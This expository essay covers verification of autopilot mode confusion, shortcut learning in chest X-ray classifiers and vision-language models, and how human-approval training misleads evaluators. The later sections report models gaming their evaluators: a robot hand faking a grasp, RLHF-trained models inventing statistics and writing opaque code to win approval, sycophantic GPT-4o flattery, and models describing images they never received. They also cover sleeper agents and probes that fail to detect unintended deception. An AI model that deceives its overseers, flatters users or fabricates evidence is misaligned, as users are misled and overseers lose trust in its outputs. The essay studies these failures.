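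Rushby (2002) compares the two descriptions using model checking, which determines whether a property holds in every state of a formal description (*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, 2020). In Rushby's paper, *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, the property is that the machine and the pilot's understanding of it agree. The model checker starts both in matching states, applies every possible event to both at once, and repeats this from each new pair of states it reaches. If it finds a pair that disagrees, it reports the sequence of events that led there. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a similar comparison, which also checks whether the interface gives users enough information to carry out their task.

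A simplified version of the A320 panel shows how the search works. Suppose the autopilot has two modes, vertical speed and path angle, and the panel has two buttons that look alike. The mode button switches between the two modes, and the metres button changes only the altitude display. The pilot thinks either button switches the mode. The autopilot starts in vertical speed mode, and the pilot knows this.

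From this starting pair, pressing the mode button moves both the autopilot and the pilot's belief to path angle, so they still agree. Pressing the metres button changes the pilot's belief but leaves the autopilot in vertical speed mode. The program has therefore found a disagreement after a single press. It goes on to try both buttons from every new pair, and stops after eight presses because they lead only to four different pairs:

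| Autopilot's mode | Pilot's belief | Shortest way to get there | What happens when the pilot dials the digits 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed | Vertical speed | Starting point | A descent of 3,300 feet per minute, as the pilot expects |
| Path angle | Path angle | Mode button | A 3.3-degree descent, as the pilot expects |
| Vertical speed | Path angle | Metres button | A descent of 3,300 feet per minute, when the pilot expects 3.3 degrees |
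| Path angle | Vertical speed | Mode button, then metres button | A 3.3-degree descent, when the pilot expects 3,300 feet per minute |

The third row is one of the possible causes of the crash that the Strasbourg inquiry considered. The search finds it without a pilot, a simulator or an accident, and can also test remedies. If the metres button has a different shape and the pilot no longer confuses it with the mode button, the program can't reach either of the last two rows. If the window shows "-3300", the pilot can still press the wrong button, but the false belief lasts only until the pilot reads the window.

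The Nantes incident would not appear in this table. After that captain pressed the mode button, he was right about the autopilot's mode but wrong about its target angle. The state machines would have to include the target as well as the mode for the program to find this problem. Each addition multiplies the number of combinations, and 20 settings with two positions each produce more than a million. If the descriptions become too detailed, there may be too many states for the program to search. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined model checking with simulations of pilots and automation to find surprises early in the design process.

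### Knowing what the user believes

The search also depends on an accurate description of the pilot. If the model in the example assumes a pilot who reads the mode letters after every press, the old display passes the test, because the letters were always present and correct, and the pilot would discover each mistake immediately. The program cannot determine whether real pilots read the letters.

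Rushby suggests basing descriptions of the operator's understanding on training materials or the advice of human factors experts. But the Strasbourg captain's training had covered both modes, and a description based on his manual would probably have shown him switching modes at the right time. If he simply forgot, his general knowledge of the autopilot was not at fault, and a model would have to allow for lapses to catch the error. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes several projects that add typical human errors to a model of the task and check whether any of them causes a violation of the requirements.

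The same survey describes a proposal to derive the operator's mental model from questionnaires, then refine and check it until it contains only what a person must understand to use the machine safely. Extracting an accurate mental model from a person "remains a challenge", according to the survey. People may describe the rules correctly in a questionnaire and still forget a step when they are busy.

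An imperfect description can still reveal a real problem. If a manual leads pilots to expect that the mode button will keep the number in the window, but the autopilot replaces it with the current slope, anyone who learned from that manual could be caught out as the captain near Nantes was. A check that finds no problem is weaker evidence, because it covers only pilots who believe and notice what the model assumes.

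## Chest X-ray classifiers that learned shortcuts

A trained image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, has no rules written by engineers, unlike the A320's autopilot, whose rules a computer can search for problems. The classifier's developers supply thousands of pictures labeled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. The program can come to rely on any pattern that improves the match. In 2020, several research groups trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. Other researchers rebuilt such classifiers and found that most of the performance came from features such as the lettering on the image and the position of the patient's shoulders.

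### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays. At hospital A, 900 come from people with the disease, and at hospital B, only 100 do. The hospitals use different machines, so their images differ slightly in brightness. A model could use that difference to identify the hospital, then answer "positive" for every image from A and "negative" for every image from B. It would be right about 900 images from each hospital, which is 90 percent accuracy, without having learned anything about the disease.

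A model may still rely on the hospital even when the images contain a real sign of disease. For example, a shadow on the lungs might appear in 85 percent of sick people and 15 percent of healthy ones. A model that relied on the shadow alone would be right 85 percent of the time, less often than one that relied on the hospital, so training favours the hospital. Using both doesn't improve accuracy. At hospital A, the shadow is missing in 135 of the 900 sick patients and 85 of the 100 healthy ones, so a patient without it is still more likely to be sick, and "positive" remains the best answer. At hospital B, where most patients are healthy, the same arithmetic makes "negative" the best answer even when the shadow is present. A model that gives probabilities would use the shadow to adjust them, but the most accurate yes-or-no rule ignores it.

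Now a third hospital starts using the model. Half of its patients are sick. Its machine resembles the one at hospital A, so the model answers "positive" for everyone and is right half the time. The model is relying on a *shortcut*, which *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions.

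Animals learn shortcuts too. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) retells the story of Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to slight changes in his questioners' faces. He could not answer when he couldn't see them. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used his name for classifiers that also rely on shortcuts.

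In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new ones from the hospitals that had supplied the training data. They could also identify with extremely high accuracy which hospital system and department an X-ray came from, and their predictions shifted accordingly.

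### The COVID-19 data

X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce in early 2020, so many developers took their positive examples from one source and their negative examples from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then also separated sick patients from healthy ones, and a model could score 100 percent on images from those sources by recognizing where each one came from.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what COVID-19 X-ray models had learned. Their preprint was published in a journal in 2021. The developers of the published models had mostly released instructions instead of the trained models, and training involves some randomness. The team therefore built a representative model, varied it, and audited hundreds of versions, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect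 COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

The team followed the usual method for building the main dataset. The positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays that volunteers and researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites. The negatives were 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health. With so few positives, a model that labeled every image negative would be right more than 99 percent of the time, so the team instead used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On new images from the same sources, the models reached an AUC of 0.992.

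### Why the usual test missed it

Developers normally set some images aside before training and test the model on them afterward. This held-out test detects a model that has memorized its training images, but it cannot detect a shortcut present throughout the collection, because the held-out images come from the same hospitals, with the same machines and lettering. In the example with hospitals A and B, the model would score about 90 percent on held-out images too. Testing it on more of them would make that figure more precise but wouldn't reveal the shortcut. Similarly, the valve light at Three Mile Island would have passed any test on a working valve.

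The score is an accurate count of right answers, but it misleads the developer, who takes it as evidence that the model can recognize COVID-19. It then misleads anyone who reads the published result. A clinician who uses the model sees its output for one patient and may form a different false belief, that something in this patient's lungs looks like COVID-19. DeGrave's example, given to the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), is a system that judges a patient to be elderly and infers a higher risk of disease. The inference might be correct, but a doctor who has already considered the patient's age would then count it twice, believing that the X-ray had added new information.

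For these models, the harm to clinicians is largely hypothetical. At least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but DeGrave did not know whether anyone used it for patient care. He thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent". Most hospitals diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Testing at other hospitals

If a model recognizes its hospitals, testing it somewhere else should expose the problem. DeGrave and colleagues used a second dataset from the region of Valencia in Spain, with 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several. They also trained models on the Spanish images and tested those on the original dataset. The AUCs were:

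| Training images | New images from the same sources | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and web collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives 0.5, so the fall from 0.992 to 0.76 removes about half of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data because the positive and negative images came from one region and were published by the same research team. But about 58 percent of the positive images and fewer than 5 percent of the negative ones were front-to-back views, which hospitals mostly take with portable machines when patients are more seriously ill. The direction of the X-ray beam was therefore a good clue to the label.

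A drop in performance at a new hospital can have other causes. Simpler models showed the same gap, so an unusual tendency of complex networks to learn shortcuts does not seem to explain it. The labels might also have meant different things in different datasets. Images from scientific papers probably show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. The gap remained when the team relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

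Passing a test at an outside hospital is weaker evidence than failing one, because some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. If men were more likely than women to test positive everywhere, a model that detected sex would do better than chance everywhere. The team found that networks trained to detect a patient's sex or the angle of the beam could still do so at the other hospitals. Shortcuts therefore probably also explained some of the diagnostic performance that remained there, and the team attributed only a minority of the original performance to signs of disease. For the same reason, the two comparisons in which Zech's networks showed no significant drop do not prove that those networks relied on signs of disease in the lungs.

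Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a classifier on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "shortcut detectives", models that each respond to a single property, such as an image's sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut. Detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can rule out only the properties that someone has thought to test.

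### Maps of what the model used

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's output. DeGrave and colleagues made theirs with a method called Expected Gradients, which blends the X-ray in steps with reference images, in this case X-rays without COVID-19. At each step, it measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output. It then multiplies this sensitivity by the difference between the pixel and the matching pixel in the reference image, and averages the results.

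Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the laterality marker, a letter showing which side of the body is which, whose style differed between the collections. Others highlighted arrows drawn on the images, the edges of the picture or the diaphragm. In one positive image, the most strongly highlighted areas were the two bottom corners, well outside the lungs.

If the highlights had all fallen on the lungs, the maps would have been reassuring. But a map is itself a signal, and it can mislead. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on what a model has learned. Their simplest example is a model with two inputs:

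f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The weights w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivity to each input, so they are also the explanation of its output. Replacing them with random numbers therefore has to change the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of real networks all at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer. In another test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so that there was nothing meaningful to learn.

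Saliency methods produce maps meant to show which parts of an image influenced a network's output. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that when researchers tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned, only two of the methods fully passed. Many of the others still drew a sensible outline of a handwritten zero for a network that could do no better than guess. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recounts that Guided Backpropagation, one of the tested methods, gave nearly the same map even after the researchers had randomized the whole network. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), a method called layer-wise relevance propagation still showed the shape of a bird after the experimenters had randomized several blocks of layers.

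One cause is that some methods multiply each pixel's sensitivity by its brightness. A black pixel has a brightness of zero, so it scores zero whatever the network's weights are. A white digit on a black background can therefore show up in the map of any network, trained or not.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly defends the methods that failed, arguing that the original tasks may have confounded the result. If an image contains only a digit, a good map and a useless one will both show the digit. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, and models were trained to respond to just one. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object for the trained models and gave visibly different maps for a random network. This weakens the case against that method, though the paper accepts that a map should depend on the model and acknowledges that nobody knows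 what the correct map looks like. Expected Gradients multiplies by a pixel difference, much like the methods that multiply by brightness, so DeGrave and colleagues needed other evidence that the highlighted features mattered.

### Changing the image

The most direct way to check for a shortcut is to change the suspected feature and see whether the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers on a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray, leaving the lungs unchanged. For the negative image, the model's estimate of the probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. The model still classified the positive image as positive, but the odds it gave fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 80 to 1.

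Any unfamiliar edit might change a model's output, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Very few of these swaps had as large an effect as the markers. In an X-ray of a patient without COVID-19, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, increased the odds of a positive prediction several hundredfold.

These edits can test only the features someone already suspects. To search more widely, the team trained a generative adversarial network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. In this kind of system, one network alters images and a second is trained to spot the alterations. The first network changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also added and removed markers and altered the image borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably put the altered images in the opposite class, so the changes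 included most of what the classifiers relied on. The lung changes show that a network can learn real signs of disease from this data even when easier clues are available.

### Answering without the X-ray

Newer medical systems are often multimodal models, which take an image together with a written question. This allows another kind of shortcut, because the wording of the question can give away the answer. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested this with 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians said required the picture. GPT-5 scored 66 percent with the pictures. Without them, most models still scored well above the 20 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 percent because it often declined to answer, which was the right response.

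In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average. In a separate test, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from missing images were skewed towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. Someone whose skin photo fails to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis, with a description of the mole, and have no reason to suspect that the model never received the photo.

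Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out questions, it outperformed the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. This is strong evidence against the benchmark, since a model can score highly on it without seeing an X-ray. It is weaker evidence that the multimodal models ignore the images, since they might use an image even if they could have guessed the answer without it.

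Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight openly available systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Instead of removing the image, they then repeated the question with another patient's X-ray. A correct answer should change only if the finding is present in one patient and absent in the other.

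One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question. Another system changed its answers about as often whether or not the condition had changed. Three multimodal systems did use the image, but when a new X-ray reversed the right answer, they changed only 48 to 54 percent of the answers they had originally gotten right. When given random noise or a photo of a cat, these three systems either gave no answer or answered "no." Their score without a real X-ray therefore depended on how often "no" was the right answer, which is a reason to be careful with tests that only remove the image.

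The mix of "yes" and "no" cases also affected the scores. A text-only model scored 92 percent on a set in which every patient had the finding, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 100. When "yes" and "no" cases counted equally, the best multimodal system beat this text-only model by about 10 percentage points on questions that required the image.

Lotfinia and colleagues also covered the area that a radiologist had marked as evidence. This changed between 18 and 34 percent of the correct answers from the three systems. These results fell between those of two radiologists, one of whom changed 38 percent of their correct answers and the other 13 percent. Signs of disease often extend beyond the marked area, so a correct answer does not always depend on it. The radiologists were still more accurate, scoring 86 and 82 percent on a balanced set of 200 cases, compared with 50 to 73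 percent for the systems. On average, the three systems gave their correct answers a lower probability when those answers depended on the marked area, so high confidence did not indicate that a system had used it.

### Removing the shortcut

The most reliable remedy is to collect data in which the shortcut doesn't work. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. If half of the images from hospital A and half from hospital B were positive, a model that only recognized the hospital would be right 50 percent of the time, so training would not favour that shortcut. Janizek told Physics World that changing the data had a sizable effect on the models, while changing the network's design had little. DeGrave and colleagues also suggest training models to estimate how severe the visible disease is, since that label depends more directly on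 the lungs than a laboratory result does.

More data of the same kind is not enough. If both hospitals contributed twice as many X-rays in the original proportions, a classifier could still score 90 percent by recognizing the hospital. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) makes the same point about extra data and presents software that summarizes a large collection and suggests images for people to check. Developers can then correct an imbalance before training, though they still have to decide which imbalances matter.

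When developers can't fix the data, they can try to train the shortcut out of the classifier. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) used adversarial training to discourage a classifier from relying on the angle of the X-ray beam. A second network learns to predict the angle from the classifier's internal calculations, while the classifier learns to detect pneumonia and make that prediction as hard as possible. Their classifier did better at an outside hospital than both a standard model and earlier methods for handling such confounders.

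This approach works only if the developer knows which shortcut to target and the data include some images where the shortcut doesn't match the diagnosis. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, a classifier that discards all information about the source also discards everything that separates sick patients from healthy ones. The early COVID-19 data were close to this, so changing the training could not have fully made up for the lack of better images.

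In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concentrated on repairing the tests for multimodal models. Across six sets of medical questions, 13 model configurations averaged 63 percent accuracy with the image and 54 percent without it. Given only the answer options, they still got 30 percent. One clue was that the correct option was sometimes noticeably longer than the rest. When the researchers edited 306 such questions to remove the difference in length, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that part of that fall may have come from the editing making wrong options more plausible.

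Wang and colleagues then assembled 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts. Without the image, the models scored 5 percent on these questions. That is worse than guessing would normally achieve, so the selection probably favoured questions whose text suggests a wrong answer. With the image, the models scored only 27 percent, but the researchers traced 29 of a sample of 70 errors to problems with the questions or the data.

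## Systems trained on human approval: a robot hand and persuasive wrong answers

The COVID-19 classifiers learned from labels that existed before training began, but many tasks have no such labels. People can usually recognize a good backflip or a helpful reply, even though they can't write down the correct joint movements or wording. *Human approval training* therefore adjusts a model towards outputs that people rate highly, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because approval is only a proxy for quality, a model can learn to get more of it without getting better at the task.

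### A hand in front of the camera

In 2017, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train simulated robots with nothing but people's opinions of short video clips. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe a loop that runs continuously:

1. A neural network called the policy controls the robot, which at first moves at random.
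2. The software picks two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the clip that comes closer to the goal, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
3. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour people choose.
4. The policy learns by trial and error to collect as much predicted reward as possible, which produces new clips for people to compare.

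If the reward predictor gives two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, the probability that a person will prefer the first is taken to be

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73 percent, and equal scores give 50 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The method needs little human time, because people judge less than 1 percent of what the robot does. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. A person made these in less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours.

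Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The policy received only an estimate of what a person watching the video would prefer, so it had no information about whether the hand was holding the object.

The formula helps explain this. Suppose one clip shows a real grasp, another shows the hand hovering, and the judges can't tell them apart. Their choices split evenly, so both clips get the same score, which is higher than the score for an attempt that visibly misses. Hovering is easier than closing the fingers around an object without knocking it away, so trial and error would probably find the hover first. Giving the reward predictor the object's exact position would not have helped, because the judges' choices did not depend on whether the hand was touching the object.

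OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. The judges could then see when the hand was only in front of the object and stop choosing those clips.

More feedback from the same camera would have made things worse, because judges who couldn't see the fault would have kept rewarding it. But further judgments can correct a fault that anyone watching can see. Christiano and colleagues found that judgments should continue throughout training. When they collected all of them at the start, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

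Park and colleagues point out that the hand fooled people without being aware of them, and attribute the deception to the structure of the training environment. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyzes the general case of training on human feedback when the judges see only part of what happened. In one of its examples, a model gives a user a pleasing answer and alters a file the user can't see, so that the answer appears true. The user approves, and training makes the model more likely to do it again.

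### How approval can rise without accuracy

Someone judging a written answer can see all of it but may not have the time or knowledge to check it. The *evaluator false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that human judges accept as right. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions before and after approval training and gets 50 right each time. The judges accept 40 of the right answers both times, but the number of wrong answers they accept rises from 20 to 32.

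| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 50 |
| Right answers that judges accept | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that judges accept | 20 | 32 |
| Approval | 60% | 72% |
| Evaluator false positive rate | 40% | 64% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 67% | 56% |

If *c* is the share of answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that judges accept, and *f* the evaluator false positive rate, then

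approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f.

Approval can therefore rise because the model is right more often, because judges recognize more of its right answers, or because they accept more of its wrong ones. A developer who sees only the approval figure can't tell which of these happened. If the developer assumed that judges were as hard to fool as before, with *t* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.4, a rise in approval from 60 to 72 percent would imply that accuracy had risen from 50 to 80 percent, although in this example it has not changed.

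### Testing it on human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured each of these quantities with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They were looking for what they call "U-sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended"), in which a model gets better at convincing people it is right even though nobody trained it to mislead them.

In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage and two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. A judge who could consult the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 judges were native English speakers hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students.

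In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and a judge had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. The ten judges were computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience, and they could run the program on tests they wrote themselves. In both tasks, judges earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers had already dropped candidates who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

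Having people judge every answer during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the reading task, they tried one that imitated people's assessments of arguments about this kind of question and another that imitated the preferences of visitors to ChatbotArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. For the programming task, a program earned its reward by passing the two simplest available tests. This was realistic, since human judges in a trial run had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

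The results below compare the models before and after training, with changes in percentage points. The 1.8-point fall in accuracy comes from *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reproduces the figure from Wen and colleagues' results.

| Task and source of reward | Accuracy | Approval | Judges' error rate | Evaluator false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ChatbotArena preferences | −1.8 | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
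| Reading, task-specific assessments | Little change | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | Little change | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the judges of the reading task did worse than chance. They also became more likely to say they were completely sure of a wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a different set of questions. Error rates rose for at least 71 percent of judges in each reading experiment and for nine of the ten programmers, so the increase does not come from a few gullible judges either. The judges also spent at least as long checking the trained model's answers. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions. In the programming task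 they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. Before training, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, but after training they looked more like real evidence. Asked about the effects of open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and a judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. The model also quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, which was harder to catch because a judge who looked up the quotation would find it.

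The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. Before training, it might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, and judges took this incoherence as a sign of error. After training, it usually kept to one side and its errors of reasoning were subtler, so judges lost that sign even though the errors remained.

Something similar happened with the programs. Judges often looked first for lines that would crash on unusual input, and the trained model wrote fewer of those. Its incorrect programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer small, separate functions. Judges who could not follow a program had to rely on tests, and wrong programs from the trained model could pass all the tests a judge wrote. In one case, the original model's program passed 58 percent of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed 33 percent. The judge noticed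 that the original model's program was wrong because its clear structure made a missing condition easy to spot, while the trained model's program passed all three of the judge's tests.

### A detector that did not carry over

If judges can't recognize a misleading answer, the model's internal activity might still reveal it. Wen and colleagues tried reading that activity with a detector called a *probe*. Other researchers had developed the probe on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt.

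To build the probe, researchers record the model's activity when it answers "yes" and "no" to whether it is a helpful AI. The difference between the two recordings gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the model's activity on a new program lies along that direction. On sleeper agents, the probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.993. On the approval-trained model, it did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues added a small neural network and tried many settings.

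A likely reason is that a sleeper agent writes code in two different ways depending on a trigger, so a probe has a clear difference to find. The approval-trained model has no such trigger. It may also have no internal record that a particular program is wrong, and a lie detector would then have nothing to detect. Wen and colleagues conclude that success on deliberately deceptive models is a poor test of methods meant to detect unintended deception.

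### The missing stories

The reading experiment has a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and reran part of it for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. They found that the software had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens before passing them to the model. They used GPT-4o to check the examples, and it classified 86 to 88 percent as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models had received only the question, the options and the argument, with none of the story.

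If a model can't find the right answer and the reward model training it can't check answers, training can only make the model more persuasive. In the original experiment, the model's accuracy was about 52 percent before training and 50 percent after, on questions where guessing scores 50 percent. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

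Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the full text of each story. They also switched to a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward increased. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but perhaps not everything that went wrong in the original experiment.

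Wen's team replied in an online version of the criticism, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that withholding the story imitated real judges, who don't have time to check long documents. This argument has some merit, since the robot hand's judges also had an incomplete view. But the reward models saw none of the passage, while Wen's own judges had three minutes with it. The original paper also claimed to study "standard, innocuous practices" and did not mention either limitation.

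The criticism doesn't refute the whole study. Chandna and colleagues examined only one of the three training set-ups in detail and did not repeat the work with human judges. A model that is right 72 percent of the time is still wrong 28 percent of the time, and they did not measure how often people would accept those wrong answers. The programming result has held up better. The software cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

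Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. They question how often this happens in ordinary training, where developers try to give both the model and its judges the information they need.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support. It compared models before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of responses received the top rating, an increase of 48 percent. In one of its three benchmarks, four kinds of misleading language became substantially more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression. These results show a change in what models write but don't show whether readers believed it, which Wen and colleagues measured directly.

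### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a product involved *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues on human ratings from the AI company Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

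Sycophancy may also have causes other than approval training. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which larger models were more sycophantic than smaller ones, but more reinforcement learning did not make models more sycophantic. They suggest that sycophancy may be a sophisticated form of imitation, since people often agree with each other in the text that models learn from. If so, training on approval could strengthen a tendency that models already have.

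On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

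OpenAI trains its models on a combination of rewards, including rewards for answers that are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also brought in more recent data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

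OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the favourable results and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please users was bound to do well. Held-out X-rays had failed to expose shortcuts for the same reason. The expert testers were more useful because they judged whether the model followed OpenAI's published principles, not whether they enjoyed talking to it.

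OpenAI's accounts show that the company did not want this result and that its measurements did not reveal it. They do not show how many people came to believe something false, such as that a bad plan was a good one. They also do not separate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the effects of the other changes, and no outside group checked the explanation. Unlike Wen's experiment, which used paid judges, OpenAI relied on the reactions of its customers, who want to feel good about a conversation as well as learn from it. Paid judges have less reason to reward flattery, particularly if they earn more for being right.

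### Giving judges more time or expertise

Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, produced the correct answers in the reading task, so careful readers can evidently get these questions right. But Wen and colleagues did not vary their own judges' time limit, and their results show only that a little extra effort was not enough. A programmer who spends longer writing the same kind of simple test will still be falsely reassured.

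Using experts doesn't always prevent the problem either. Wen's programmers were experienced, but the trained model still fooled them more often. At OpenAI, experts noticed a problem, but the company gave more weight to the numbers. It has since promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process.

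*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many safety methods assume human input improves a model's behaviour. But if each round of correction also pushes the model towards agreeing with the person, more oversight could worsen the fault it was meant to fix.

### Using AI to help the judges

Another approach is to give judges an AI assistant. A second model might criticize the first one's answer, or two models might argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such methods had not tested them on the subtle, misleading errors that judges need help with.

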